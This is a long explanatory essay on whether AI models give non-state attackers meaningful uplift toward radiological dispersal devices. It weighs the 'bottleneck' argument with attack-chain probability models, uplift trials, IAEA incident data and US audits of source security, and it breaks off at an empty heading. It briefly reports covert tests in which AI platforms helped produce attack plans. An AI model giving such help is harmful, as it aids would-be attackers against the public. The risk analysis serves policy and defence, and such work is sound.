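# Does AI help non-state actors build dirty bombs? The bottleneck argument and its evidence

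## What a dirty bomb is and what "uplift" means

A dirty bomb is a device that spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Specialists call it a radiological dispersal device, and most people picture one that uses a conventional explosive. Security researchers were writing about the danger long before language models existed. A chatbot could now help someone build one, since it will explain technical subjects at any hour to a person with no training or state backing. But many analysts think AI changes this particular threat very little, because the radioactive material is scarce and a chatbot can only supply know-how.

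### Contamination more than casualties

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from a chain reaction in fissile material (plutonium or enriched uranium). A dirty bomb involves no chain reaction and needs no fissile material. According to the *Backgrounder on Dirty Bombs* from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a nuclear explosion is millions of times more powerful than a dirty bomb. It could spread radiation over thousands of square miles, while a dirty bomb would contaminate an area within a few blocks or miles of the blast.

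Most dirty bombs would not release enough radiation to kill people or make them severely ill, and the NRC expects the explosive itself to do more bodily harm than the radioactive material. Radioactive material becomes less concentrated as it spreads, and people can reduce their exposure by sheltering or by leaving the area quickly. The contamination is harder to remove. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism Threats* (2024) describes a plausible aftermath in which the authorities close several city blocks, the clean-up is long and costly, and the local economy suffers even after the clean-up because people still fear the area. The report does not rule out deaths, but both it and the NRC use the phrase "weapon of mass disruption", which fits the expected damage better than "mass destruction".

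Much of that damage comes from fear. The National Academies committee warned that a radiological device could do very little physical harm and still have far-reaching psychological and political effects, and that false information after an attack could discourage people from following instructions that would protect them. The committee thought AI could make such disinformation worse. AI could therefore increase the harm from a dirty bomb without helping anyone build one.

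The radioactive material is in ordinary civilian use. Practically every country has radioactive sources, meaning radioactive material made for use in medicine, industry or research, according to *What are Radioactive Sources?* from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Hospitals treat cancer with them, and manufacturers sterilise medical supplies with them. In the United States, the NRC and its partner states administer more than 22,000 licences for radioactive materials. The NRC says the vast majority of these materials would be of no use in a dirty bomb.

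Radioactive sources vary widely in strength, so the IAEA's *Categorization of Radioactive Sources* (2005) ranks them by risk in five categories to help governments match the strictness of their controls to the danger. Category 1 is the most dangerous. Being close to an unshielded Category 1 amount for a few minutes to an hour would probably be fatal, according to the US Department of Energy's *Categorization of Radioactive Sealed Sources*. A Category 5 source, the least dangerous, could not permanently injure anyone, according to MIIC's *Categorization of Generators and other Radiation Sources* (2025), a Jamaican government document based on the IAEA guide.

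### Knowing more and achieving more

A woman's car won't start, and she has never repaired one. After an evening with the manual, she suspects the starter motor but isn't sure, and she has a rough list of things to do. She then describes the noise the car makes to an AI tutor, which explains why it points to the starter motor and helps her write a clear list of steps in a sensible order. She now knows more and has a better plan, but the car still doesn't start.

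People who assess AI risk would call her a novice, a person with little or no training in the relevant field. The manual is her baseline, the help she could have used anyway. For weapons, the baseline is usually internet search and published literature. Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than without it, so her uplift is how much more she can do with the tutor than with the manual. Comparing the tutor with no help at all would overstate her uplift.

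To repair the car, she has to find the fault, get a new part, take out the old one and fit the replacement, and the repair fails if any step does. Security analysts describe an attack in the same way, as an attack chain, which is a series of steps that must all succeed. The binding constraint is the step that limits the outcome, so making other steps easier changes little. If she can't buy a starter motor, the part is the binding constraint, and even a perfect tutor won't get the car fixed. If a nearby shop has one, she is limited by her knowledge or manual skill, and a tutor may determine whether she can fix the car.

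Some of the work depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill gained by practice that is hard to pass on in writing, such as how to loosen a rusted bolt without snapping it. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 analysis of a biology trial, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans compare it to cooking, where a good recipe book does not make a Michelin-starred chef. But they also found from the transcripts that the models often gave the novices wrong advice. When AI help fails to produce results, the cause may therefore be a constraint that no text could ease, or it may be bad advice, which better models can fix.

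### How researchers measure uplift

The definition of uplift given above is common but not universal, so two organisations can both report "no uplift" and mean different things. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of standards for experiments that randomly give some people AI access, lists several conflicting uses of the word. The research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from AI access as uplift. The UK's AI safety institute has tied uplift studies to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. OpenAI has, in rare cases, used the word for improvements from one model version to the next, with no human in the comparison.

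Even with an agreed definition there is a choice of arithmetic. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a ratio:

U = (performance of people with AI) ÷ (performance of people without it)

A value of 1 means that the model added nothing. They give U = 5 as an example of the smallest effect that should worry safety researchers. By contrast, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, look at the difference in scores in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.) They treat uplift as material only if a score rises by at least a tenth of its scale and the rise is statistically significant.

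In the garage example, these two standards can give opposite verdicts. Suppose that 2 novices in 100 can rebuild a gearbox with the manual and 10 in 100 can with the tutor. The ratio of 5 is enough to worry Vaccaro and colleagues, but the rise of 8 percentage points falls short of the bar that Gupta and colleagues set. Now suppose that 50 in 100 can change the brake pads with the manual and 60 in 100 can with the tutor. The rise of 10 points just meets that bar, but the ratio is only 1.2. Mass-casualty attacks resemble the gearbox because the chance of success is low to begin with, so AI can multiply the risk while adding only a few percentage points to it. If nobody succeeds without AI but some do with it, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a flag for the closest scrutiny.

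Uplift results also depend on who counts as a novice. For the radiological part of their study, Gupta and colleagues required participants to have taken at least one college-level course that touched on radiation, and excluded anyone who had finished an undergraduate degree in physics or a related field. The results may not hold for a complete beginner or a trained engineer.

The baseline can also be unreliable. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that members of the group without AI may secretly use it, which shrinks the measured difference. A trial that finds no significant difference also doesn't prove that uplift is absent, because the trial may have been too small to detect it. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers who claim safety to show that any effect lies within limits set in advance.

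### Three questions that people confuse

Whether AI helps an attacker involves at least three separate questions: whether a model can output dangerous facts, whether it improves a novice's plan, and whether it makes a successful attack more likely. But news stories and policy papers often treat evidence about what a chatbot will write as evidence about what an attacker could do.

Testers can find out whether a model states dangerous facts by prompting it. *Artificial Intelligence*, a November 2026 report from GAO, which audits for the US Congress, describes covert tests in which common AI platforms helped produce attack plans, though none of the tests were radiological. Much safety testing takes this form. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that these tests tend to stop once harmful content appears and rarely check what a motivated person could have done with an ordinary web search. A model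 that repeats dangerous facts found in a library book has failed a test of its safeguards (the measures meant to stop it from giving dangerous help), but it has not necessarily given anyone an advantage.

To find out whether a model improves people's plans, researchers have to compare them with plans written without it. Gupta and colleagues had 527 non-experts write plans across the four CBRN fields, some with a pre-release model and some with only a search engine. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing which were which. The share of cases in which they judged that the model had given expert-level instruction ranged from 19% in biology to 69% in chemistry. Yet plans improved materially only in the radiological field, so expert-sounding output was evidently no guide to whether the model helped.

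Whether an attack would succeed depends on things no written plan can settle, such as whether the attacker gets the material, has the practical skill and escapes notice. No experiment can measure the chance of success directly. Nobody carried out the plans in the Amazon study, and Gupta and colleagues call the graders' estimates of success "projective rather than empirically grounded". Style can also mislead graders. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists superficial fluency as one way AI raises scores without raising the ability they are meant to measure. There are few past cases to study, since the National Academies knew of no terrorist acquisition of a dirty bomb in the fifteen years after a US commission reported on the threat in 2008. Estimates of how far AI raises the chance of a successful attack therefore have to be inferred from the other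 two questions and from assumptions about the remaining steps of an attack.

### The bottleneck argument

The main obstacle to building a dirty bomb is obtaining suitable radioactive material, which an AI model cannot supply. Help with the other steps does not make the material easier to obtain, so AI adds little to the chance of an attack.

Nicolò Miotto made a version of the bottleneck argument in April 2024 in *The potential terrorist use of large language models*, published by the European Leadership Network. Miotto argued that AI was more likely to help with chemical and biological weapons than with radiological ones, because radiological material is hard to acquire, but added that experts disagreed about how worried to be. The clearest statement of the argument comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. Its *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* says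 the main bottleneck is "access to high-quality nuclear material rather than hazardous nuclear knowledge".

That sentence is about nuclear material in guarded facilities, however, which dirty bombs do not need. The National Academies committee agreed that fissile material is the greatest barrier to an improvised nuclear weapon, but judged the materials for a dirty bomb more available and often less secure, and the technical barriers much lower. If the material is easier to get, obtaining it may not be the main obstacle for every attacker, and know-how would matter more than the argument implies.

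Whether AI supplies only know-how is also disputed. The same Frontier Model Forum paper calls AI a possible "accelerant" of existing threats because it might help people plan their way past the barriers around nuclear material. If so, AI could at least somewhat ease the binding constraint, which is getting the material, without supplying any.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes terrorist groups as cautious and short of resources, with few elite scientists and good reason to avoid experiments that might expose them to surveillance. It also notes that AI lets less-trained people do work that once took experts. Readers will expect AI to help these groups a good deal if they give this point more weight than the groups' caution, and little otherwise.

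Some of the disagreement is about which mistake is worse. In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) complain that hypothetical AI weapons dominate the headlines while states keep using and developing real ones, and they fear this will leave the United States unprepared for an actual incident. Vaccaro and colleagues hold that failing to detect a model that pushes an attacker past a catastrophic threshold is worse than a false alarm. Neither position establishes how large the uplift is, but they lead people who have read the same inconclusive trial to opposite views of what to do about it.

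## How the bottleneck argument works

People usually put the bottleneck argument in a sentence or two. In full, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An attack with a dirty bomb succeeds only if every step in the attack chain succeeds.
2. Getting the radioactive material is the hardest step.
3. AI helps mainly by providing information, which does not supply the material.
4. Therefore AI changes the total risk of an attack very little.

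### Are the premises true?

It is almost true by definition that every step is necessary, because analysts only count something as a step if the attack can't do without it. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, tell modellers to leave out anything that an attacker would merely find nice to have. But an attacker may have several ways to complete a step. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, point this out for biological weapons. If any one of several independent routes is enough, the chance of completing the step is

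p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

where p₁ to pₙ are the chances of success by each route. Three routes with a 1% chance each give almost 3%. An analyst who considers only one of them will think the step about three times as hard as it is, and will have too much faith in the bottleneck.

The bottleneck argument assumes that obtaining radioactive material is the hardest step. This is an empirical claim, and it may be true for some attackers but not others. The Frontier Model Forum's claim supports it only indirectly, because that claim is about nuclear material.

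History supports the premise about information. Bomb-making manuals have been freely available for decades without producing a surge in sophisticated attacks, according to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), because carrying out an attack was the hard part. But readers can't ask a manual questions. In *A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs*, Stewart (2024) distinguishes two kinds of help a model could give. It could outline a production process, which Stewart thought would add little to what books and the web already offer. It could also diagnose what has gone wrong from a user's description, photographs or log files, which is closer to having an expert present. Stewart left open whether models could pass on tacit knowledge in this way. According to *AI and Bomb Plots*, a technical report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, some plotters already get such tailored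 help from other terrorists online, and help from AI is beginning to resemble it.

### The weakest link and the product

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow until someone specifies how the steps combine. The simplest answer is the weakest-link model, in which the chance of a successful attack equals the chance of completing the hardest step:

P = the smallest of p₁, p₂, …, pₙ

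If obtaining radioactive material is literally the binding constraint on an attack, the bottleneck argument succeeds completely, because help with anything else does nothing as long as the material remains the hardest step.

In the product model, the chance of a successful attack is the chance of each step multiplied together:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here p₂ is the chance of completing the second step for an attacker who has completed the first, p₃ is the chance of completing the third for an attacker who has completed both, and so on. Anterola and colleagues use this model and note that it is exact when the probabilities are defined this way, since it follows from the rules of probability and doesn't require the steps to be independent. Doubling any one probability while the others stay the same doubles the overall chance of success, however easy or hard that step is.

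Suppose an attack has four steps, with the chances of success shown in the table. The numbers are invented and don't indicate how likely a real attack is. "Avoiding interdiction" means the authorities don't stop the attack.

| Step | Chance of success (invented) | Total if this step were certain | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the material | 0.02 | 0.05 | 50-fold |
| Having the know-how | 0.5 | 0.002 | 2-fold |
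| Avoiding interdiction | 0.2 | 0.005 | 5-fold |
| Achieving the intended effect | 0.5 | 0.002 | 2-fold |

The overall chance of success is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.001, or one success in 1,000 attempts. An AI model that gave every attacker perfect know-how would raise it to two in 1,000. A more realistic model that raised the chance of having the know-how from 0.5 to 0.6 would increase the overall chance by only a fifth. Guaranteed access to the material would multiply it by 50.

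The bottleneck argument also does fairly well in the product model, but for a different reason. AI can't help much with know-how in the example because attackers already have a one-in-two chance of completing that step. Even raising that chance to 1 would only double their overall chance of success. In general, improving a step can multiply the overall chance by at most 1/p, where p is the current chance of completing that step. The limit for know-how is therefore the same however hard the material is to get.

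If the chance of having the know-how were 0.05 instead of 0.5, material would still be the hardest step, so all three premises would still be true. But the total would be 0.0001, and perfect know-how would raise it 20-fold, to 0.002. The argument therefore also needs the premise that attackers who get the material usually have enough know-how already, or could get it without AI. Its supporters seldom state this premise.

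There is some reason to think AI can help less with a dirty bomb than with a nuclear weapon, because a dirty bomb is much simpler and leaves less for a model to teach. That simplicity is also why people worry about dirty bombs. AI can add more for a complete novice, whose know-how may be closer to 0.05 than to 0.5.

### When the weakest-link model is right

The weakest-link model is sometimes correct because steps can depend on each other. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 would-be attackers, 20 can get the material and 500 have the know-how. If the 20 all belong to well-organised groups with trained members, they already have the know-how, so AI can't help them with it. Teaching the 500 who lack it achieves nothing because none of them can get the material. The number who can do both stays at 20, the limit set by the hardest step.

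Now suppose the 20 are people who happen to have access to material but no relevant training, and only two of them have the know-how. Perfect advice would raise the number of attackers with both from two to 20. In both cases half of the 1,000 have the know-how and one in 50 can get the material, yet AI adds no capable attackers in the first case and multiplies their number by up to ten in the second. The effect depends on how much the people who can get the material already know, which an average over everyone who might want to attack doesn't show.

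Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that simple risk models often treat the steps of an attack as independent or only weakly related. They describe Bayesian networks, probability models that record which steps depend on which, as a better way to represent an attack, though experts find it hard to supply all the numbers. Anterola and colleagues handle dependence by estimating each step separately for each type of attacker, since a team that has passed one laboratory stage has probably shown skills it needs for the next. They admit that experts still dispute whether such estimates capture the dependence properly.

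In the same paper, Anterola and colleagues also make a stronger version of the bottleneck argument than the product model supports. They write that even very large gains at the informational stages may not raise the chance of success much while the physical stages remain very hard. That is right in percentage points, since perfect know-how in the table adds only a tenth of a point. But it also doubles the chance of success and therefore the expected harm, which they calculate as the number of attempts times the chance of success times the harm from each success. Whether a doubling counts as "very little" depends on how large the expected harm was to begin with.

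### AI could help with several steps

The bottleneck argument assumes that AI affects only one step. If AI makes each of the four steps in the table one and a half times as likely to succeed, the overall chance of success rises about fivefold (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1), which is more than perfect know-how alone could achieve. None of those gains would look alarming in a test of a single step. GovAI says AI could help bomb plotters by improving their technical skill and by making them harder to detect. Law enforcement foils a large fraction of bomb plots, so avoiding detection may matter as much as skill.

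Help with many steps could also change who succeeds. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modelled a chain of steps leading to a biological attack, with a few powerful actors and many weak ones. When the chain is long, the likely perpetrator is powerful, because weak actors almost never complete every step. When it is shorter, the likely perpetrator can quickly become a weak actor, because there are so many of them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one strong actor has a 0.9 chance of completing each step, and that 10,000 weak actors each have a 0.1 chance. With seven steps, the expected number of successes is about 0.5 for the strong actor and 0.001 for all the weak ones together. With three steps, it is about 0.7 for the strong actor and 10 for the weak ones. Making a step very easy has nearly the same effect as removing it. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose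 AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) uses this result to argue that a protein-design model could matter by easing four of the seven steps in a biological attack, even if it doesn't enable an attacker to complete all seven on its own.

Defenders of the bottleneck argument can doubt that AI helps with much beyond know-how. Many attacks fail because of stress, inexperience or bad logistics, and CSIS expects these problems to remain despite AI. Sandberg and Nelson's model also partly supports the defenders, because when some steps are harder than others, the hardest one is the main limit on what actors can do. But the Frontier Model Forum lists three capabilities that could in theory weaken the barriers around nuclear sites: piecing together public information, refining plans and deceiving staff. All three involve information, and they affect steps other than technical know-how. The defenders'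 reply is therefore weaker for steps that depend on planning than for those that depend on physical objects and practised skill.

### More people could try

The bottleneck argument is about the chance that an attempt succeeds, which is only one of the four factors Murray and colleagues use to calculate risk. The others are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year and the damage from each success. If there were ten attempts a year, each with a 0.001 chance of success, there would be one success a century on average. If AI encouraged another 40 attempts a year with the same chance, there would be one every 20 years, even though no step had become easier.

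*Dark Speculation* (2025), drawing on the work of the AI risk analyst Holden Karnofsky, describes how AI might help people build biological weapons. Few people both know how to make such a weapon and want to use one, but AI could give the necessary skills to those who want to use one. Some of them may never have tried because they thought the task was beyond them.

The obvious reply is that newcomers would be less capable than existing attackers and would still have no material. If the 40 extra attempts had a tenth of the usual chance of success, they would raise the expected number of successes by 40%, compared with 400% if the newcomers were equally capable. The strength of this reply therefore depends on how quickly ability falls as the number of attackers grows. CSIS expects AI to make low-level attackers modestly more competent but doesn't expect a dramatic increase in highly sophisticated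 attacks. It adds that even small improvements matter where lone attackers are already a serious risk.

Evidence from cybercrime suggests that the number of attempts matters. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack. In seven of them, the AI systems of the time increased the estimated risk, and none of the four factors was the main cause across the nine. The increase in attempts is probably smaller for dirty bombs, because someone who needs radioactive material can't easily try again the next day, as a hacker can.

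### Attackers could choose another weapon

An attacker who can't get radioactive material may turn to something else, such as chemical or biological weapons, which AI is more likely to help with, according to the European Leadership Network paper. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI could also help with conventional attacks, which often fail because of technical incompetence and poor logistics. It criticises organisations for doing relatively little about conventional threats from AI when they have done a good deal to reduce CBRN ones. If AI improves these alternatives, the risk from dirty bombs could fall while the total harm from terrorism rises.

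The bottleneck argument is only about dirty bombs, so this doesn't refute it. But the argument can't be used to conclude that AI adds little to terrorism in general, because a bottleneck that stops one weapon doesn't stop the others.

How often terrorists would switch weapons is uncertain, because they tend to stay with what works. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade, according to CSIS. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, a May 2026 article in the journal *CTC Sentinel*, gives the example of al-Qaeda, which invested heavily in chemical, biological and radiological weapons from the 1990s and has yet to show a serious operational capability. So attackers who give up on radioactive material seem more likely to fall back on guns and ordinary explosives than to try another exotic weapon. For the same reason, many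 conventional attackers are unlikely to switch to dirty bombs because a chatbot explained them.

### The constraint could loosen

A bottleneck that exists today may not last. Anterola and colleagues call the reassurance from physical barriers in biology "a monitored, time-limited assumption rather than a standing fact". They cite AI systems that design gene-editing experiments for people without expertise, and others that use smart glasses and robots to assist with laboratory work in real time. As machines take over more of the practical work, steps that used to require hands-on training come to require only instructions, which AI can supply.

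Proponents of the bottleneck argument see no comparable change coming for radioactive material. A robot can do a scientist's lab work, but neither a robot nor a chatbot can turn information into a radioactive source. The Frontier Model Forum also distinguishes the nuclear field from biology and cybersecurity by its inherent physical barriers and long-established security systems.

That reply covers only the ways AI itself might make material easier to get. Poorer security or weaker regulation would also make it easier to get, regardless of AI, and would make AI's help with know-how more dangerous. If the chance of getting the material in the table rose from 0.02 to 0.2, the total would rise from 0.001 to 0.01. Perfect know-how would still double the total, but that would now add 1 percentage point instead of 0.1. A government that relies on the bottleneck therefore has to keep checking that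 material is still hard to get.

### What evidence would count

If the damage from a successful attack stays the same, the product model gives a simple formula for how much AI changes the risk:

(risk with AI) ÷ (risk without AI) = (A′ ÷ A) × (p₁′ ÷ p₁) × (p₂′ ÷ p₂) × … × (pₙ′ ÷ pₙ)

A is the number of attempts in a year, p₁ to pₙ are the chances of completing each step, and the prime marks the values with AI. Three kinds of evidence would fill it in:

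- **The baseline success of each step.** This is the chance that a particular type of attacker, who has completed the earlier steps, completes the next one without AI. It determines how much room AI has to help.
- **AI's effect on each step.** This is uplift measured step by step, and it has to cover the practical steps as well as the planning.
- **AI's effect on the number of attempts.** This includes people who would not otherwise have tried, repeated attempts by the same people, and people who switch to or from another weapon.

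Baselines are easiest to estimate where attacks are common. Murray and colleagues start from historical rates and incident reports, then ask experts to check the results. They tested this process by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. Any such check would be less convincing for biological weapons because, as Anterola and colleagues point out, sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that no record exists to correct a wrong estimate. A complete dirty bomb attack presents the same difficulty, although some related events, such as arrests and the loss of control of a source, do leave records.

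Measuring AI's effect requires results for individual steps, because a single score for a whole plan can hide a large gain at one step or count a gain that makes no practical difference. Anterola and colleagues found no published biology exercise that covered the full chain, estimated every stage, started from an explicit baseline and had been validated across companies. There is also no agreed way to combine such results. The code of practice for the EU's AI Act calls for developers to use "state of the art" methods, but according to Jackson and colleagues there is no consensus on what those are.

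The number of attempts is probably the hardest to estimate. In Murray and colleagues' cyber study, nine cybersecurity experts estimated AI's effects and disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and attempts, than about the chance of completing a step. Probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, but the number of people who might attempt an attack because of AI has no such limit.

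Of these unknowns, the most relevant to the bottleneck argument is how often someone who has obtained material would lack the know-how to use it. If the chance that they already have the know-how is 0.8, perfect advice can increase the risk by only a quarter, but if that chance is 0.05, perfect advice could multiply the risk by up to 20 times.

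## Access to radioactive material

The bottleneck argument assumes that radioactive material is hard to get. How hard it is depends largely on how governments license, guard and track radioactive sources, and the evidence on these sources is less complete than the evidence on nuclear material.

### The 2025 workshops

The claim that nuclear material is the main bottleneck comes from the Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026), which summarises discussions the Forum held in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a non-governmental organisation. AI developers and nuclear security specialists had little contact before then. Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, describe two virtual meetings between the groups, in July and October, and separate consultations. The Forum also mentions in-person workshops. Neither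 paper names the participants.

The organisers asked participants which AI capabilities would most help someone steal nuclear material or sabotage a nuclear facility. They also asked what assessing that risk requires that assessing risks to cybersecurity or other infrastructure does not, which countermeasures would work best, and who could put them in place.

Lackner and Kara argue that a modern nuclear weapon is probably beyond any non-state group, but that a group might manage a crude one using information that is already public. In their view, such groups therefore lack nuclear material rather than knowledge. States keep most of this material in facilities with armed guards and fortified barriers. The argument is much older than language models. According to the National Academies, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment wrote in 1977 that a small group could possibly design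 a crude nuclear explosive if somebody provided the fissile material.

If the dangerous knowledge is already public, a model that refuses to repeat it protects very little. The Forum suggests that testing and strengthening security at nuclear sites may make more sense than concentrating on what AI models can do. Lackner and Kara also expect the work to fall disproportionately on the nuclear security community. These conclusions suit AI developers, whom the Forum represents, and the Forum funded the workshops. But Lackner and Kara present the findings as their own, and the National Academies committee had already reached the same view about fissile material in 2024. A bigger limitation is that the workshops collected expert opinion and made no measurements. The Forum calls its analysis preliminary.

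### Radioactive sources were out of scope

The workshops concentrated on two outcomes: theft of nuclear material usable in a nuclear device, and sabotage of a nuclear facility that causes a large release of radiation. Neither is a dirty bomb attack. Lackner and Kara say in a footnote that the security of facilities holding high-activity radioactive material raises the same concern, but that they left those facilities out to keep the scope well defined. The experts therefore did not find that access to radioactive sources is the main obstacle to a dirty bomb, and citing the workshops for that claim is extrapolation. The mistake is easy to make because the "Category I" nuclear material in the workshops sounds like the Category 1 radioactive sources that the IAEA ranks as most dangerous, although the two categories belong to different scales.

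There are good reasons to doubt that the finding transfers to radioactive sources. Under the graded approach to nuclear security, weapons-usable material gets the strictest protection, and less dangerous material gets less by design. Governments can also reduce the stock of fissile material, as the United States and Russia did when they diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium into reactor fuel. Radioactive sources, by contrast, have to be where people use them. The National Academies committee wrote that commercial and medical materials remain widely distributed around the world, and that some have been abandoned or are under little or no control. Partly for this reason, it judged a dirty bomb more likely than an improvised nuclear device.

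However, the committee was comparing radioactive sources with some of the most closely guarded substances in the world, such as plutonium. A source can be far easier to get than those and still be out of reach for nearly everyone who might want one.

A dirty bomb takes less know-how to build than a nuclear device, so AI can help less with it, but the material is also easier to get. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting the material for a nuclear device and a 5% chance of having the know-how to use it. For a dirty bomb, suppose the chances are 2% and 50%. Perfect advice from an AI model would raise the chance of having both from 0.0005% to 0.01% for the nuclear device and from 1% to 2% for the dirty bomb. The first is a 20-fold increase and the second only a doubling, but the second adds about a hundred times as many percentage points. AI could therefore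 make a smaller proportional difference to dirty bombs and still lead to more additional dirty bombs than nuclear devices, though each would do far less harm than a nuclear explosion.

### Lost, stolen and trafficked material

The main official record of missing material is the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database. According to the IAEA's *Incidents of nuclear and other radioactive material out of regulatory control* (2024), it contains confirmed incidents, ranging from theft and attempted sale to improper disposal, that participating states report voluntarily. The table shows how the IAEA classifies these incidents by intent. The long-run figures come from Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, and the 2024 figures come from the IAEA (2025).

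| Link to trafficking or malicious use | 1993–2025 | Share of 1993–2025 total | 2024 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed or likely | 359 | 8% | 3 |
| Undetermined | 1,120 | 24% | 21 |
| Absent or unlikely | 3,147 | 68% | 123 |
| Total | 4,626 | 100% | 147 |

The 359 incidents in the top row average about 11 a year worldwide. The true number could be much higher, because if all the undetermined cases were malicious, the share would rise from 8% to 32%. States also reported 730 thefts and attempted thefts over the period, about 22 a year. Nearly 4% of the reported thefts had a confirmed link to trafficking, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026).

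The IAEA describes the typical trafficking case as opportunistic, with ad hoc planning and little technical skill. Where investigators could establish a motive, it was usually money. Some sellers offer material that isn't radioactive. This fits the idea that a would-be attacker can't easily buy what they need. But the IAEA has also seen a few better-organised cases in the past decade, involving people with a record of trafficking or other crime. Its database doesn't include undetected sales, and it doesn't know how many sales succeed. It says that an illicit market is difficult to characterise accurately.

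The totals are also a poor guide to how much dangerous material is missing, because they count weak sources along with strong ones and include incidents that don't involve a source. About 60% of incidents involved radioactive material other than nuclear material, 14% involved nuclear material, and the rest involved contaminated or other items.

Trends are even harder to interpret. States reported 236 incidents in 2025, up from 147 the year before, but the IAEA attributes the increase to late reports of earlier events. A jump in 2006 and 2007 came from one country changing its reporting practices. Since then the number has fluctuated around 180 a year. Only 34 of the 145 participating states reported anything in 2025. The others may have had no incidents, failed to notice them or chosen not to report them. Better detection also raises the count, so a country may report more incidents because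 its security has improved.

The database doesn't show how many people tried to get material for an attack or how many of them succeeded, and an analyst would need both numbers to estimate the chance of success. If AI began to help thieves or smugglers, the rise in recorded incidents would be hard to distinguish from one caused by better detection or reporting. The figures do show that material regularly goes missing and that most known cases are unrelated to terrorism.

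### What the US audits concluded

GAO, the US congressional auditor, concluded in a 2022 audit that vulnerabilities persisted in the NRC's controls on purchases of high-risk radioactive material. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024) reviews the status of its recommendations since 2012. The NRC had not implemented 11 of its 18, while the other agencies, which deal with nuclear security, weapons of mass destruction and border protection, had implemented almost all of theirs.

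Much of the dispute is about which harms should count. GAO wants the NRC to consider the social and economic consequences of a dirty bomb when it decides how strictly to protect material. According to the NRC, GAO assumed in a 2019 audit that a large dirty bomb could cause up to $30 billion in damage and clean-up costs, and about 1,500 deaths from the evacuation. A regulator who considers mainly radiation injuries will see less need for strict controls than one who also counts business closures and evacuation deaths. GAO found that this difference had led other agencies to set up programmes to secure materials that, in GAO's view, the NRC's rules leave vulnerable.

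In December 2022, NRC staff proposed to the commissioners stronger checks on licence applicants and on some transfers of material (NRC, 2024). The following month, the NRC's chair wrote to GAO about the agency's response to the 2022 audit. But the Commission did not pursue the proposal, and by June 2024 the NRC had confirmed that it was stopping nearly all work on GAO's outstanding recommendations. GAO then asked Congress to consider ordering the NRC to act. The NRC neither agreed nor disagreed with GAO's report.

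These audits weaken any version of the bottleneck argument that assumes access to material is fixed. They are weaker evidence about the risk of an attack, because they can show that one barrier is lower than it should be but don't estimate how likely a hostile person is to get past it and all the others.

The rules are changing again. In April 2026 the NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026) proposed revising the physical security requirements for the two most dangerous categories of source. A timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) gave 23 November 2026 as the planned date for the final rule. In May the NRC (2026) separately proposed licensing changes that would reduce the burden on applicants and remove requirements it considers unnecessary. Reducing paperwork would not necessarily make material easier to steal or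 buy, but if any of the removed requirements had been stopping people who would misuse it, access to material would become less of a bottleneck without any help from AI.

### How governments can tighten the bottleneck

Licensing limits who may own a radioactive source, but works only if the authorities can tell a genuine user from an impostor. Physical security protects the source once a legitimate user has it. The Forum describes the usual strategy at nuclear sites as detection, delay and response. The operator notices an intruder, and barriers slow the intruder down so that guards or police have time to arrive. The layers of security are independent so that one failure doesn't expose the material. Sites with less dangerous material use fewer or simpler layers.

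Tracking helps the authorities notice that a source is missing and establish who last had it. This can shorten the time a thief has before anyone starts looking, though it doesn't stop the theft. GAO wants Congress to consider requiring central tracking for more materials than the NRC tracks now. Countries can also collect sources that are no longer needed, as the United States does through its Off-Site Source Recovery Project. The National Academies committee noted that a great deal of material remains in circulation despite such efforts.

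For some purposes, users can replace a radioactive source with a machine that produces radiation electrically, such as an X-ray machine or the linear accelerators that many hospitals use to treat cancer. These machines contain no radioactive source, so even a well-planned theft would not yield one. But they can be expensive, and they need a reliable power supply and trained technicians, which not every hospital has. The old source also has to go somewhere safe, or replacement adds to the stock of unwanted radioactive material.

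All these measures work whether or not an attacker uses AI. Halving the chance of getting the material would cancel out a doubling of the risk from better know-how. Governments can still control who gets a licence even if they can't control what people learn from chatbots or do with downloaded models.

### When a state supplies the material

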